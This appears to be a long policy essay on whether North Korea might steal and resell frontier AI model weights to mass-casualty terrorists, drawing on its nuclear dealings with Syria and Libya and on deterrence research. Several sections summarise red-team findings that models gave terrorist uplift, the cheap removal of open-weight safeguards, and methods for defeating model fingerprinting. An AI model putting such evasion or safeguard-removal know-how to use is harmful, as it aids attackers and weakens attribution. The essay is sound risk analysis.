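The IAEA's report of 1 September 2026 described about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at the site. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), 55 tonnes of it were in fuel rods, and the fuel had been made in Syria. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so the rods would have roughly filled a reactor of the same size.

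At al-Kibar, workers had dug up a cooling structure that the agency judged consistent with a reactor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that one of the three related sites was meant partly for "planned reprocessing activities". The lack of such evidence had given Hayden low confidence about a weapons programme. Syria apparently intended to extract the plutonium, though nobody has shown that it built a reprocessing plant.

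On 9 September the IAEA's board closed the case unanimously, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026). In its resolution, the board ended the finding against Syria but asked Grossi to keep reporting on the excavation.

The IAEA has not investigated North Korea's part, and Grossi said the board had not asked him to. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) calls the reactor "similar to the DPRK's Yongbyon facility", a similarity already known in 2008. Pescali (2026), in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, argues that the IAEA has closed the legal case without explaining the role of the North Korean suppliers, when no UN panel is left to pursue them.

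### Denials, money and fuel

Assad's government always denied that al-Kibar was nuclear, but the new government has in effect withdrawn that denial. North Korea called the story a fabrication in 2007. During nuclear talks the following year, it agreed only to acknowledge that the United States was concerned about its exports.

Iran's delegation to the IAEA objects in *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) to how the agency reached its early conclusions, saying it should not base its findings solely on satellite images, speculation and third-party information. That criticism was reasonable while Syria was keeping inspectors out, but it is much weaker now that they have handled the fuel.

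Iran may also have paid for the reactor. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman wrote that Iran financed the project, but that Israeli and American intelligence disagreed about whether it knew what the money was for. In 2008 an adviser to Israel's National Security Council told the Guardian that Iran was to receive some of the plutonium. Hans Rühle, a former German defence official, wrote in 2009 that Israel believed Iran had paid North Korea between $1 billion and $2 billion, which would be about as much as North Korea earned from two decades of missile sales. The American briefing did not name Iran as a partner, and no document or inspection has confirmed any of these claims.

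For years, the missing fuel was the best reason to doubt the Israeli account, because a reactor cannot start without fuel and nobody had found a fuel plant or a store of uranium. The 2026 discoveries largely answer that objection, but Al Majalla notes that the IAEA has not established when the rods were made. If Syria made them after the strike, the reactor was not two months from starting.

The origin of the uranium is also unknown. Since the 1980s Syria had run, with the IAEA's help, a small plant near Homs that extracted uranium from phosphates, but 73 tonnes is a lot for a pilot plant. Sonia Farrey, who spoke for Britain at the September meeting, said there was "a wider story to be told". Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, asked for further reports on where the material came from. North Korea mines its own uranium and knew how to make this type of fuel, so it is an obvious suspect for supplying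 both the uranium and the fuel plant, but so far there is no public proof of either.

### The uranium in Libya

In a second nuclear case, North Korea may not have known about the buyer, Libya. In December 2003, Libya agreed to give up a secret weapons programme that it had mostly bought from the network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. The goods included a large cylinder that had arrived in 2001 with about 1.7 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. Fully enriched, that would yield five or six kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, short of the roughly 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

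In early 2005 American officials told Asian governments that the material came from North Korea. They relied partly on traces of plutonium on the cylinder that resembled plutonium from Yongbyon, but such traces can only show where the cylinder had been, not who filled it. The uranium also matched no samples from other countries. That was also weak evidence, because the officials had no sample of North Korean uranium hexafluoride for comparison. The IAEA later leaned towards a North Korean origin.

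The Washington Post then reported that the United States had left out an important part of the story. According to its sources, North Korea had supplied the material to Pakistan, and Khan's network had sold it on to Libya. The officials it interviewed had no evidence that North Korea knew about the sale to Libya. If the report is right, a customer of North Korea's resold nuclear material to a third party within a few years, much sooner than Iran passed its old rockets to Hezbollah.

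### Supplies for Syria's chemical weapons centre

North Korea kept dealing with Syria after the reactor was destroyed. In March 2018 the UN panel of experts reported more than 40 previously undisclosed shipments from North Korea between 2012 and 2017 to companies acting for Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre. Some of the shipments contained missile parts.

Others looked more like equipment for a chemical plant. In January 2017 two countries each stopped a shipment of acid-resistant tiles on its way to Damascus. The panel counted five such deliveries under a contract between the arms dealer KOMID and a Syrian company linked to the centre. The tiles in the two seized cargoes could have covered about 5,000 square metres, and a government told the panel they were suitable for the interior walls of a chemical factory. The panel also reported that North Korean technicians had brought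 special valves and thermometers to Syria in 2016.

These goods have ordinary industrial uses, and the panel did not show that any of them went into a weapon. Syria told the panel that the only North Koreans in the country were coaches and athletes. Pyongyang denied helping with chemical weapons and said it had none itself, which few governments believe.

These shipments of tiles and valves were more serious than they might seem because of who was buying them. A sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs in August 2013 killed hundreds of people, and Western governments blamed Assad. Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and surrendered its declared stockpile. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN-backed investigators held the Syrian government responsible. North Korea was supplying the organisation behind Syria's chemical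 weapons at about the time that Syria was using them, and was evidently not deterred by Syria's willingness to kill civilians with poison gas. A mass-casualty misuser can be a state, and Syria under Assad comes closest to being one of all the customers described so far.

### What the reactor cost North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The same day, President Bush warned that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to other states or to terrorists. In February 2007, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, North Korea agreed to shut down its Yongbyon reactor in return for fuel oil and other benefits.

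Israel gave Washington the photographs that spring, and the talks continued. On 3 October, less than four weeks after the strike, the six governments published a new agreement in which North Korea "reaffirmed its commitment not to transfer nuclear materials, technology, or know-how". The American negotiators knew that North Korea had been making such transfers.

North Korea continued to receive rewards after the April 2008 briefing. In June it submitted a declaration of its nuclear activities and blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon. In October the United States removed it from its list of countries that sponsor terrorism. The Security Council imposed new sanctions in 2009, but in response to a second nuclear test. The UN panel described North Korean nuclear transfers to Syria in a report it finished in May 2010, but the Council did not agree to publish the report until November, according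 to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UN Report on North Korean Sanctions Violations* (2010).

On one reading, North Korea got away with selling a hostile government the means to make plutonium. The United States caught it, but the threat to hold it accountable led to almost nothing. A leader in Pyongyang could reasonably have concluded that such sales were fairly safe. The later shipments to Syria's chemical weapons centre suggest that the strike on the reactor did not deter North Korea from dealing with Syria.

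Defenders of the American policy can point out that Israel had already destroyed the reactor North Korea sold. Syria lost years of work, and no other government is known to have bought a reactor from Pyongyang since. Japan's public broadcaster reported that ten North Koreans had died in the bombing, though nobody has confirmed this. Washington was also lenient because it wanted to close Yongbyon, which was producing plutonium for actual bombs. Bush said he had kept the discovery quiet partly to avoid provoking Syria into a war.

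The first reading seems to better describe what the seller learned. The air strike punished the buyer, and North Korea presumably kept whatever it had been paid. The strike may well have discouraged other governments from buying a reactor, because a reactor is large, takes years to build and cannot be moved. A buyer of model weights would have less reason to fear an air strike.

### The limits of the precedent

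North Korea knew Syria well after decades of alliance, and Assad had strong reasons to keep the purchase secret and to keep control of the plutonium. A terrorist group could offer none of that reassurance. About ten years after the first contacts, Syria still had no plutonium and no known bomb design. It would have had to finish the reactor, run it, build a reprocessing plant and make a weapon.

Even a careful state buyer can lose control of what it buys. The Islamic State held the area around al-Kibar for about three years from 2014, and might have captured the reactor if Israel had not destroyed it. The uranium stayed hidden near Damascus through nearly 14 years of civil war. It could not have fuelled a nuclear explosion, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that material of this kind could be used in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactivity with ordinary explosives. Syria's new officials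 told the Americans that they had not known it was there.

As far as anyone knows, North Korea has also held back its most dangerous goods. By 2007 it had enough plutonium for several bombs and had tested one, but there is no known case of it selling a finished nuclear weapon, plutonium or highly enriched uranium to anyone, or nuclear material of any kind to a terrorist group.

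## Whether North Korea would pass a model to mass killers

As far as anyone knows, North Korea has never sold a nuclear weapon. Whether it would also refrain from selling a stolen AI model depends partly on why it has held back. Fear of punishment might deter it from selling a model too, but a wish to keep scarce plutonium for its own bombs would not, because it could sell a copy of the model and still have its own.

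### The argument that states will not arm terrorists

The best-known argument that fear is enough comes from two American political scientists, Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. It has four steps:

1. A leader who did not fear retaliation could attack an enemy directly. Giving terrorists a bomb makes sense only for a leader who does fear it and hopes to stay anonymous.
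2. Investigators usually find out which group carried out a very deadly attack.
3. Once they know the group, they can work out which government helped it, because few governments sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors.
4. A leader who understands this will be as reluctant to give terrorists a bomb as to use one.

The evidence for the second step comes from a decade of conventional attacks recorded in the Global Terrorism Database. Investigators identified the attackers more often when more people died, in 40% of attacks with up to four deaths and 73% of those with more than 100, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013) reports that investigators identified the attackers in 36 of the 37 attacks (97%) that killed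 at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 86%.

The third step assumes that a government would stake its survival only on a group it had trusted for years, which would make the connection easy to guess. International Security's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a short version of the argument, gives the example that Pakistan would hardly entrust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. Pakistan was the only country Lieber and Press found that both sponsored terrorism and had enough material for a bomb. North Korea had the material, so they evidently did not count it as a sponsor.

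They rely less on laboratory analysis of nuclear material than American officials do. They think investigators mostly identify attackers through intercepted calls, informers, routine police work and tips from allies. Many of these methods would also work against a group that had used a stolen model.

### Objections

Lieber and Press claim only that governments will not deliberately hand over nuclear weapons. A reader asked them whether a state could escape punishment by blaming a semi-independent part of its security forces. Press imagined an adviser suggesting that Iran's leader give Hezbollah two bombs and blame a rogue commander. He predicted that the adviser would be hanged, because no sane leader would count on furious enemies accepting the excuse. But he agreed that a real rogue commander might get a bomb if a regime collapsed, a danger the article had not assessed.

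The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted the conclusion but considered the case far-fetched. It was more worried about theft, because the world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium and some countries guarded theirs badly.

Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, found the argument persuasive but noted that it assumes the supplier is a state, when it could be an individual like A.Q. Khan. Leah also asked what stops states from giving terrorists other military equipment. Often nothing does. Iran, for example, has supplied rockets to Hezbollah. Kim Jong Un would probably be very careful with a frontier model if he thought of it as something like a nuclear bomb. But his own units would mainly want it for hacking, and he might treat it as just another hacking tool.

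Biological attacks may also be harder to trace than bombings. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. More deaths would have brought a larger investigation, but this one was already among the largest in the FBI's history.

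The argument also fits North Korea less well than Iran because Lieber and Press have in mind a government that wants the attack to happen, while North Korea would want the money. It could not earn that money by carrying out the attack itself, so the first step of the argument does not apply. It would need only a buyer who paid, not a trusted partner, and investigators who looked through the buyer's past allies might not find North Korea among them. The argument still partly applies, because a seller who expects severe punishment will probably refuse to sell.

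### Chestnut's smuggling networks

*The “Sopranos State”?* (Chestnut, 2005), a Stanford thesis, collected known cases of North Korean drug smuggling, counterfeiting and other contraband between 1976 and 2004. By the end of that period, crime was bringing in hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps as much as arms sales. Working with criminal partners gave the government some deniability. Chestnut concluded that the same smuggling methods could move a small amount of nuclear material.

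Chestnut's later article, *Illicit Activity and Proliferation* (2007), is more worrying. Some of the smuggling networks involved terrorist groups, and others had distributed counterfeit money and goods in the United States. The thesis leaned towards the view that the leadership controlled the trade, but in the article Chestnut found that this control had weakened over time. Chestnut therefore thought there was good reason to fear nuclear exports, with or without the regime's authorisation.

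Chestnut did not expect North Korea to sell nuclear material as casually as drugs. Chestnut's thesis describes a regime that avoids conspicuous smuggling methods and weighs costs and benefits, with no moral objection to crime or terrorism. Officials Chestnut interviewed thought a nuclear sale would require surplus material, a buyer who could pay a very high price, and a good chance of keeping the deal secret.

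North Korea's own promises are weak evidence. In May 2004 a senior official told the American writer Selig Harrison that "we would never allow such transfers to al-Qaeda or anyone else". Less than a year later a deputy foreign minister told him that North Korea could give nuclear weapons to terrorists, and might do so if the United States cornered it.

North Korea's stockpile has grown considerably since then, and no sale of a bomb or bomb material has come to light. This is mild evidence that a surplus alone is not enough to make it sell, and that fear or caution has helped to hold it back.

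With stolen weights, however, North Korea would have a surplus from the start, because it could sell a copy and keep the original. The sale would also be easier to keep secret. The only serious difficulty would be the price, since few people who want to kill at random have millions of dollars.

The leadership would also find it harder to keep control of a model than of a bomb. Guards would notice a missing bomb, but a hacker can copy a file without removing the original. Even if Kim insisted on approving every sale, he might not know how many copies his units had made.

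### The American warning of 2006

On the day of North Korea's first nuclear test, President Bush threatened to hold the country "fully accountable" for nuclear transfers to other states or "non-state entities", according to the White House's *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test* (2006). Nine days later he told ABC News that a transfer to Iran or al-Qaeda would bring "a grave consequence" but would not say what, the Associated Press reported in *Bush* (2006).

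North Korea was helping Syria build a reactor at the time and suffered little for it, which makes the warning look weak. But the United States might react very differently to an attack that had killed its own citizens.

Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, argues that threats could work against North Korea if Washington designed them better. He considered it the only nuclear state whose leaders might deliberately sell nuclear material to terrorists if they did not fear retaliation. His main proposals were:

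- The United States should say that it would act on strong evidence, even if the evidence was not conclusive.
- It should not accept the excuse that a sale was unauthorised, because it could rarely find out and a guilty government would always say so.
- It should agree on standards of evidence beforehand with Japan and South Korea, which North Korea could attack in return.
- It should retaliate against military targets without using nuclear weapons or overthrowing the regime, so that North Korea still had a reason to help find any other bombs it had sold.

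Much of this could apply to a stolen model. If Kim knew that the United States would accept no excuses, he would have a reason to watch his hacking units closely. But North Korea could help less after an attack, because it could name the buyers but not recover the copies.

Levi opposed threatening Russia and Pakistan over poor nuclear security, because a government that expects punishment may hide a theft. An AI developer that expected blame for losing its model's weights might also keep quiet, and then nobody else would know to look for them.

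In February 2008 the president's national security adviser widened the threat to any state or group "supporting or enabling terrorist efforts to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction". That wording could cover the sale of an AI model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, although nobody had AI models in mind then.

The threat of retaliation can deter North Korea from selling a model even if it would probably get away with the sale. Suppose terrorists used a stolen model in an attack on the United States. To catch North Korea, investigators would have to identify the group, discover that it had used a model, recognise which one, and trace the supplier. If they had a 97% chance of identifying the group and a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the other three steps, the chance of catching North Korea would be about 12%. For the leadership, a 12% risk of American air strikes would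 be a terrible trade for a $10 million sale, when its hackers took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit in a single theft.

This assumes the seller expects an attack. A hacker who sells a model to what looks like a ransomware gang may not consider the risk of American air strikes.

### A missile, a reactor, plutonium and a file

North Korea's restraint over nuclear material is most relevant if selling a model would be similar to selling that material. The comparison below counts both plutonium and highly enriched uranium as fissile material.

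| | Missile | Reactor | Fissile material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Millions of dollars | Years of construction | Months or years of production | Almost nothing |
| Visibility in transit | High | Low for parts, high for the building | Low | Very low |
| Tracing the source | Parts and markings point to the maker | Design and purchases point to the supplier | Composition may point to the producer | Tests may point to the developer, but not to the thief |
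| Taking it back | Possible until someone fires it | An air strike can destroy it | Possible if someone finds it | Practically impossible |
| Danger to the seller | Seizures and sanctions | Possible military action, though little happened over Syria | Explicit threat of retaliation | No explicit threat; the developer may discover the theft |
| Time from sale to harm | Possibly days | Ten years or more | Probably months or years | Days for hacking, months or years for a biological attack |

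On most of these points, weights would be easier or safer to sell. The long delay between the sale and a biological attack could give the police more time to discover the plot, but it could also make the seller worry less and leave investigators with older evidence.

Unlike a missile sold to Syria, a model could also hurt its seller, through rival thefts or a disease that spread to North Korea.

### Tracing a stolen model

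Investigators who found an unmodified copy of a model on a terrorist's computer could identify it by comparing its weights with the developer's. A copy would be harder to identify if a thief had trained it further, compressed it or merged it with another model, and researchers have been looking for features that survive such changes.

One way to test whether two models are related is to give them the same questions and compare the patterns of numbers inside them. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that this can make unrelated models look related. They compared seven models with no common ancestor and got an average similarity of 0.69, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. An earlier method had treated only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models were unrelated. One model even scored higher with an unrelated model (0.685) than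 with a later version of itself (0.674). This is probably because models trained on similar data for similar tasks develop similar patterns.

A court that relied on such scores might therefore blame the owner of an unrelated model. Tang and colleagues propose looking at how the pattern changes from one layer of the model to the next. In their tests, this distinguished related models from unrelated ones even after further training, compression or merging. But the method requires access to the inside of the suspect model, and the seven models they compared had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

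Without the file, investigators can only ask the model questions. *Stemma* (2026) describes a method that chooses 40 exam questions for each model and looks for related models that answer similarly. Its test set contains 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, including compressed and merged versions. These are public models, and their makers were not trying to hide where the models came from.

A thief would try to keep the model from being recognised. *iSeal* (2025) points out that someone who has stolen a model controls both the weights and the system that delivers the answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten ways of recognising a model from its answers and found that a hostile operator could defeat most of them almost completely while keeping the model useful. Several of the ten rely on secret questions and replies,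 much like the passphrase Banerjee suggested. A passphrase should still work against a careless thief, but not reliably against a skilled one.

Plutonium traced to Yongbyon would make North Korea the obvious suspect, but even a perfect match for a stolen model would only identify the developer it was stolen from, such as OpenAI. Evidence against North Korea would have to come from payments, messages, informers or traces the hackers left in the company's network. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within days, but copying a model leaves no public record like the ledger that shows where stolen coins go.

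The weights might help identify a reseller. If two groups had copies with the same unusual modification, the copies probably came from a common source. But unmodified copies would be identical, so investigators could not tell from the files which buyer had leaked one.

### Direct sales, resale and leaks

North Korea is unlikely to knowingly sell a model to a group that wants to kill thousands of people. None of the armed groups it is known to have sold to clearly fits that description. The payment would be small compared with North Korea's income, and an attack could bring American retaliation. Lieber and Press's argument is strongest for a knowing sale, because the leadership would understand what it was risking.

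North Korea could also sell to such a group by mistake. Its hackers already work with criminals, who often hide their identities, so a terrorist could claim to run a ransomware gang. A seller with a sales quota might not check that claim carefully. The terrorist could also use a false identity, as North Korean IT workers do when they get hired under false names with fake CVs.

Resale would take at least two deals, one in which North Korea sells the model and another in which the buyer sells it on. Some of North Korea's missile customers later became a source of weapons for others, though sometimes only after a decade or more. Criminals who bought a model would probably resell it much faster, because its price would be falling and they would want to recover what they paid. They would also have less reason than a government to care who bought it next.

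Mass killers could get the model through a leak, without a further sale. An unhappy gang member could publish the weights, or North Korea could do so after a developer refused to pay a ransom. Nasery and colleagues mention a case from 2024 in which an anonymous user published an internal model that a company had shared privately with early users. A ransomware gang's members could certainly do the same. Leaked weights would be free, so even a group with no money could get a copy.

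A model would therefore most likely reach a mass killer through resale or a leak after a sale to criminals. But the leadership would most likely sell to a single government, which would be one of the safer buyers for everyone else. The fourth premise, that the buyers would include people who would use the model to cause mass casualties, is doubtful for a sale that Kim approves but fairly plausible for a smaller unit's sale to a gang.

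The fifth premise, that fear of punishment would not stop the transfer, is weakest for direct sales. Fear would probably prevent a direct sale that the leadership knew about, but it would do much less to prevent resale or a leak, because the person who passed on the model might have no connection with North Korea.

### What terrorists would gain

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, and his team tested what AI models will do for terrorists. He reported the results in a 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. The team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They tried each request once, without follow-up questions or tricks to get around a refusal.

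About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Fifteen of the 27 models did so at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Only four of the 27 were closed, so at least eleven of the fifteen were open-weight. Two models with their safeguards deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Open-weight models weaken the case that terrorists need a stolen model. Hadley thinks people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and he cites a case where doing so for a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $200. Researchers have also done it with Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Removing the safeguards can make a model somewhat worse. But a group that wants a model without safeguards can already get one for free, so the only advantage of a stolen model would be greater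 ability.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It also tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin but failed to kill anyone with them, despite having laboratories, trained scientists and a great deal of money. There have been very few groups like Aum, but such a group could afford a stolen model and might benefit from its expert advice. Some of Aum's failures were practical, however, and nobody knows how far a model could have made up for a lack of laboratory experience.

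Most terrorists are much less ambitious. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These attackers did not need a frontier model. Hadley notes that explosives were among the subjects models refused most often, but that models were much more likely to help with planning and secrecy. An earlier article in the same journal argued that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that they prefer cheap and simple technology. Hadley agrees with most of this but thinks a free model without safeguards is that kind of technology.

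The head start would also be short if free models lag by only a few months in biology, as they do in hacking. A group that needed two years for a biological attack could then wait for free models to catch up. But developers might stop publishing their most capable models. Hadley suggests a restricted release, or none, for very capable models whose safeguards are easy to remove. If developers followed this advice, terrorists would find it harder to get a dangerous model for free, but a stolen one would become more valuable.

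The largest models also need several expensive servers, which most terrorists do not have. Hadley describes a way around this, in which someone hosts a frontier model without safeguards in a country that tolerates it, and customers use it over the internet. He has open-weight models in mind, but North Korea or a criminal buyer could do the same with stolen weights. The sixth premise is that the recipient could run the model and would gain something from it. This is more plausible for such a service than for a terrorist cell with its own copy, though free models limit the gain in both cases.

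### An illustrative calculation

The judgements so far suggest the six premises are not equally likely, so the example below uses different values for them. The values are invented, and each assumes the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Illustrative chance | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea can take the weights | 40% | 40% |
| It thinks them worth taking | 50% | 20% |
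| It sells them or rents out access | 30% | 6% |
| They reach a mass-casualty misuser | 10% | 0.6% |
| Fear of punishment does not stop it | 50% | 0.3% |
| The recipient can use the model and gains from it | 20% | 0.06% |

The chance that a would-be mass killer gets useful help comes to about 1 in 1,700. Even with that help, an attack could still fail for many other reasons.

The estimate depends most on the chance that the stolen model reaches a mass killer and the chance that it offers more than a free model would, because both are low and very uncertain. Raising them to 50% and 60% respectively would increase the estimate fifteenfold, to 0.9%. If North Korea were certain to steal the weights, the estimate would rise only to 0.15%. Better evidence about resale and free models would therefore improve the estimate more than another study of North Korea's hacking skills.

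Multiplying the premises' probabilities works only if people estimate each one assuming the earlier premises are true, and they often estimate them separately. Suppose there is an even chance that the stolen model is far ahead of the free ones. If it is, each of the six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is not, a 10% chance, with the premises otherwise independent. Each premise alone then has a 50% chance, but all six hold about 27% of the time. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of 17.

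In reality, the premises are connected less neatly. A model far ahead of the free ones, for example, would be more useful to a terrorist but harder to steal, because its developer would guard it better. The table also leaves out some of the danger, because North Korea could bypass the sequence by publishing the weights without selling them to anyone.

### Possible responses

Threatening retaliation is easy and might discourage the leadership from approving a risky sale, but it would not stop a gang member from leaking the weights. Levi thought the United States should also demonstrate its skill at tracing nuclear material by investigating even small smuggling cases and publishing the results. For AI, this would mean publicly tracing stolen or leaked models. Levi recognised that failed investigations would reveal how easy it is to escape. That danger is greater for models because matching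 a copy to the stolen model does not identify the thief.

Recorded Future wants governments to treat access to AI as a sanctions matter, as they already treat missile technology and semiconductors, and notes that the MSMT does not yet list AI access as a separate category. Another sanction would have little effect on North Korea itself. It would mainly affect those who deal with the country, such as a company that rents servers to a North Korean front or a broker who finds a buyer. The measure would be weakest in China and Russia, where North Korea is most likely to find servers and where the authorities have the least interest in helping to enforce it.

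Hadley thinks companies that run open-weight models for customers should check anyone who makes large-scale use of models without safeguards. Such checks might also catch someone running a stolen model on rented servers, if the company recognised the model. They would at least make it harder to run a service secretly in countries that enforced them.

Governments could directly target the transfer of a stolen model from North Korea to mass killers by putting pressure on brokers. Chestnut recommends going after people who are important to a smuggling network and hard to replace, most likely those who connect North Korea with criminal organisations. This takes patient intelligence work, and governments have not always assigned enough people to it. In 2001 the CIA reportedly had one person following North Korea's finances. Brokers who sell files are harder to find than those who ship missiles,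 but they still have to find buyers and collect payment, and the police can pose as buyers.

Pressure on North Korea's income could backfire. Chestnut discusses the argument that a regime cut off from its other illegal earnings might become desperate enough to sell nuclear material. The same could apply to a stolen model, particularly for a unit that has to fund itself. Paying North Korea to stop is not promising either, because the regime would have to admit to crimes it denies, and Chestnut doubts that it would trust the payments to continue.

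Salisbury and Dolzikova divide their recommendations on missile and nuclear exports between discouraging North Korea from selling and reducing the number of its customers. Reducing the number of customers for a stolen model would require reaching resellers as well as the first buyer, and doing so quickly. Governments have had decades to persuade countries like Egypt to stop buying North Korean missiles, but a stolen model could change hands several times in its first few months.
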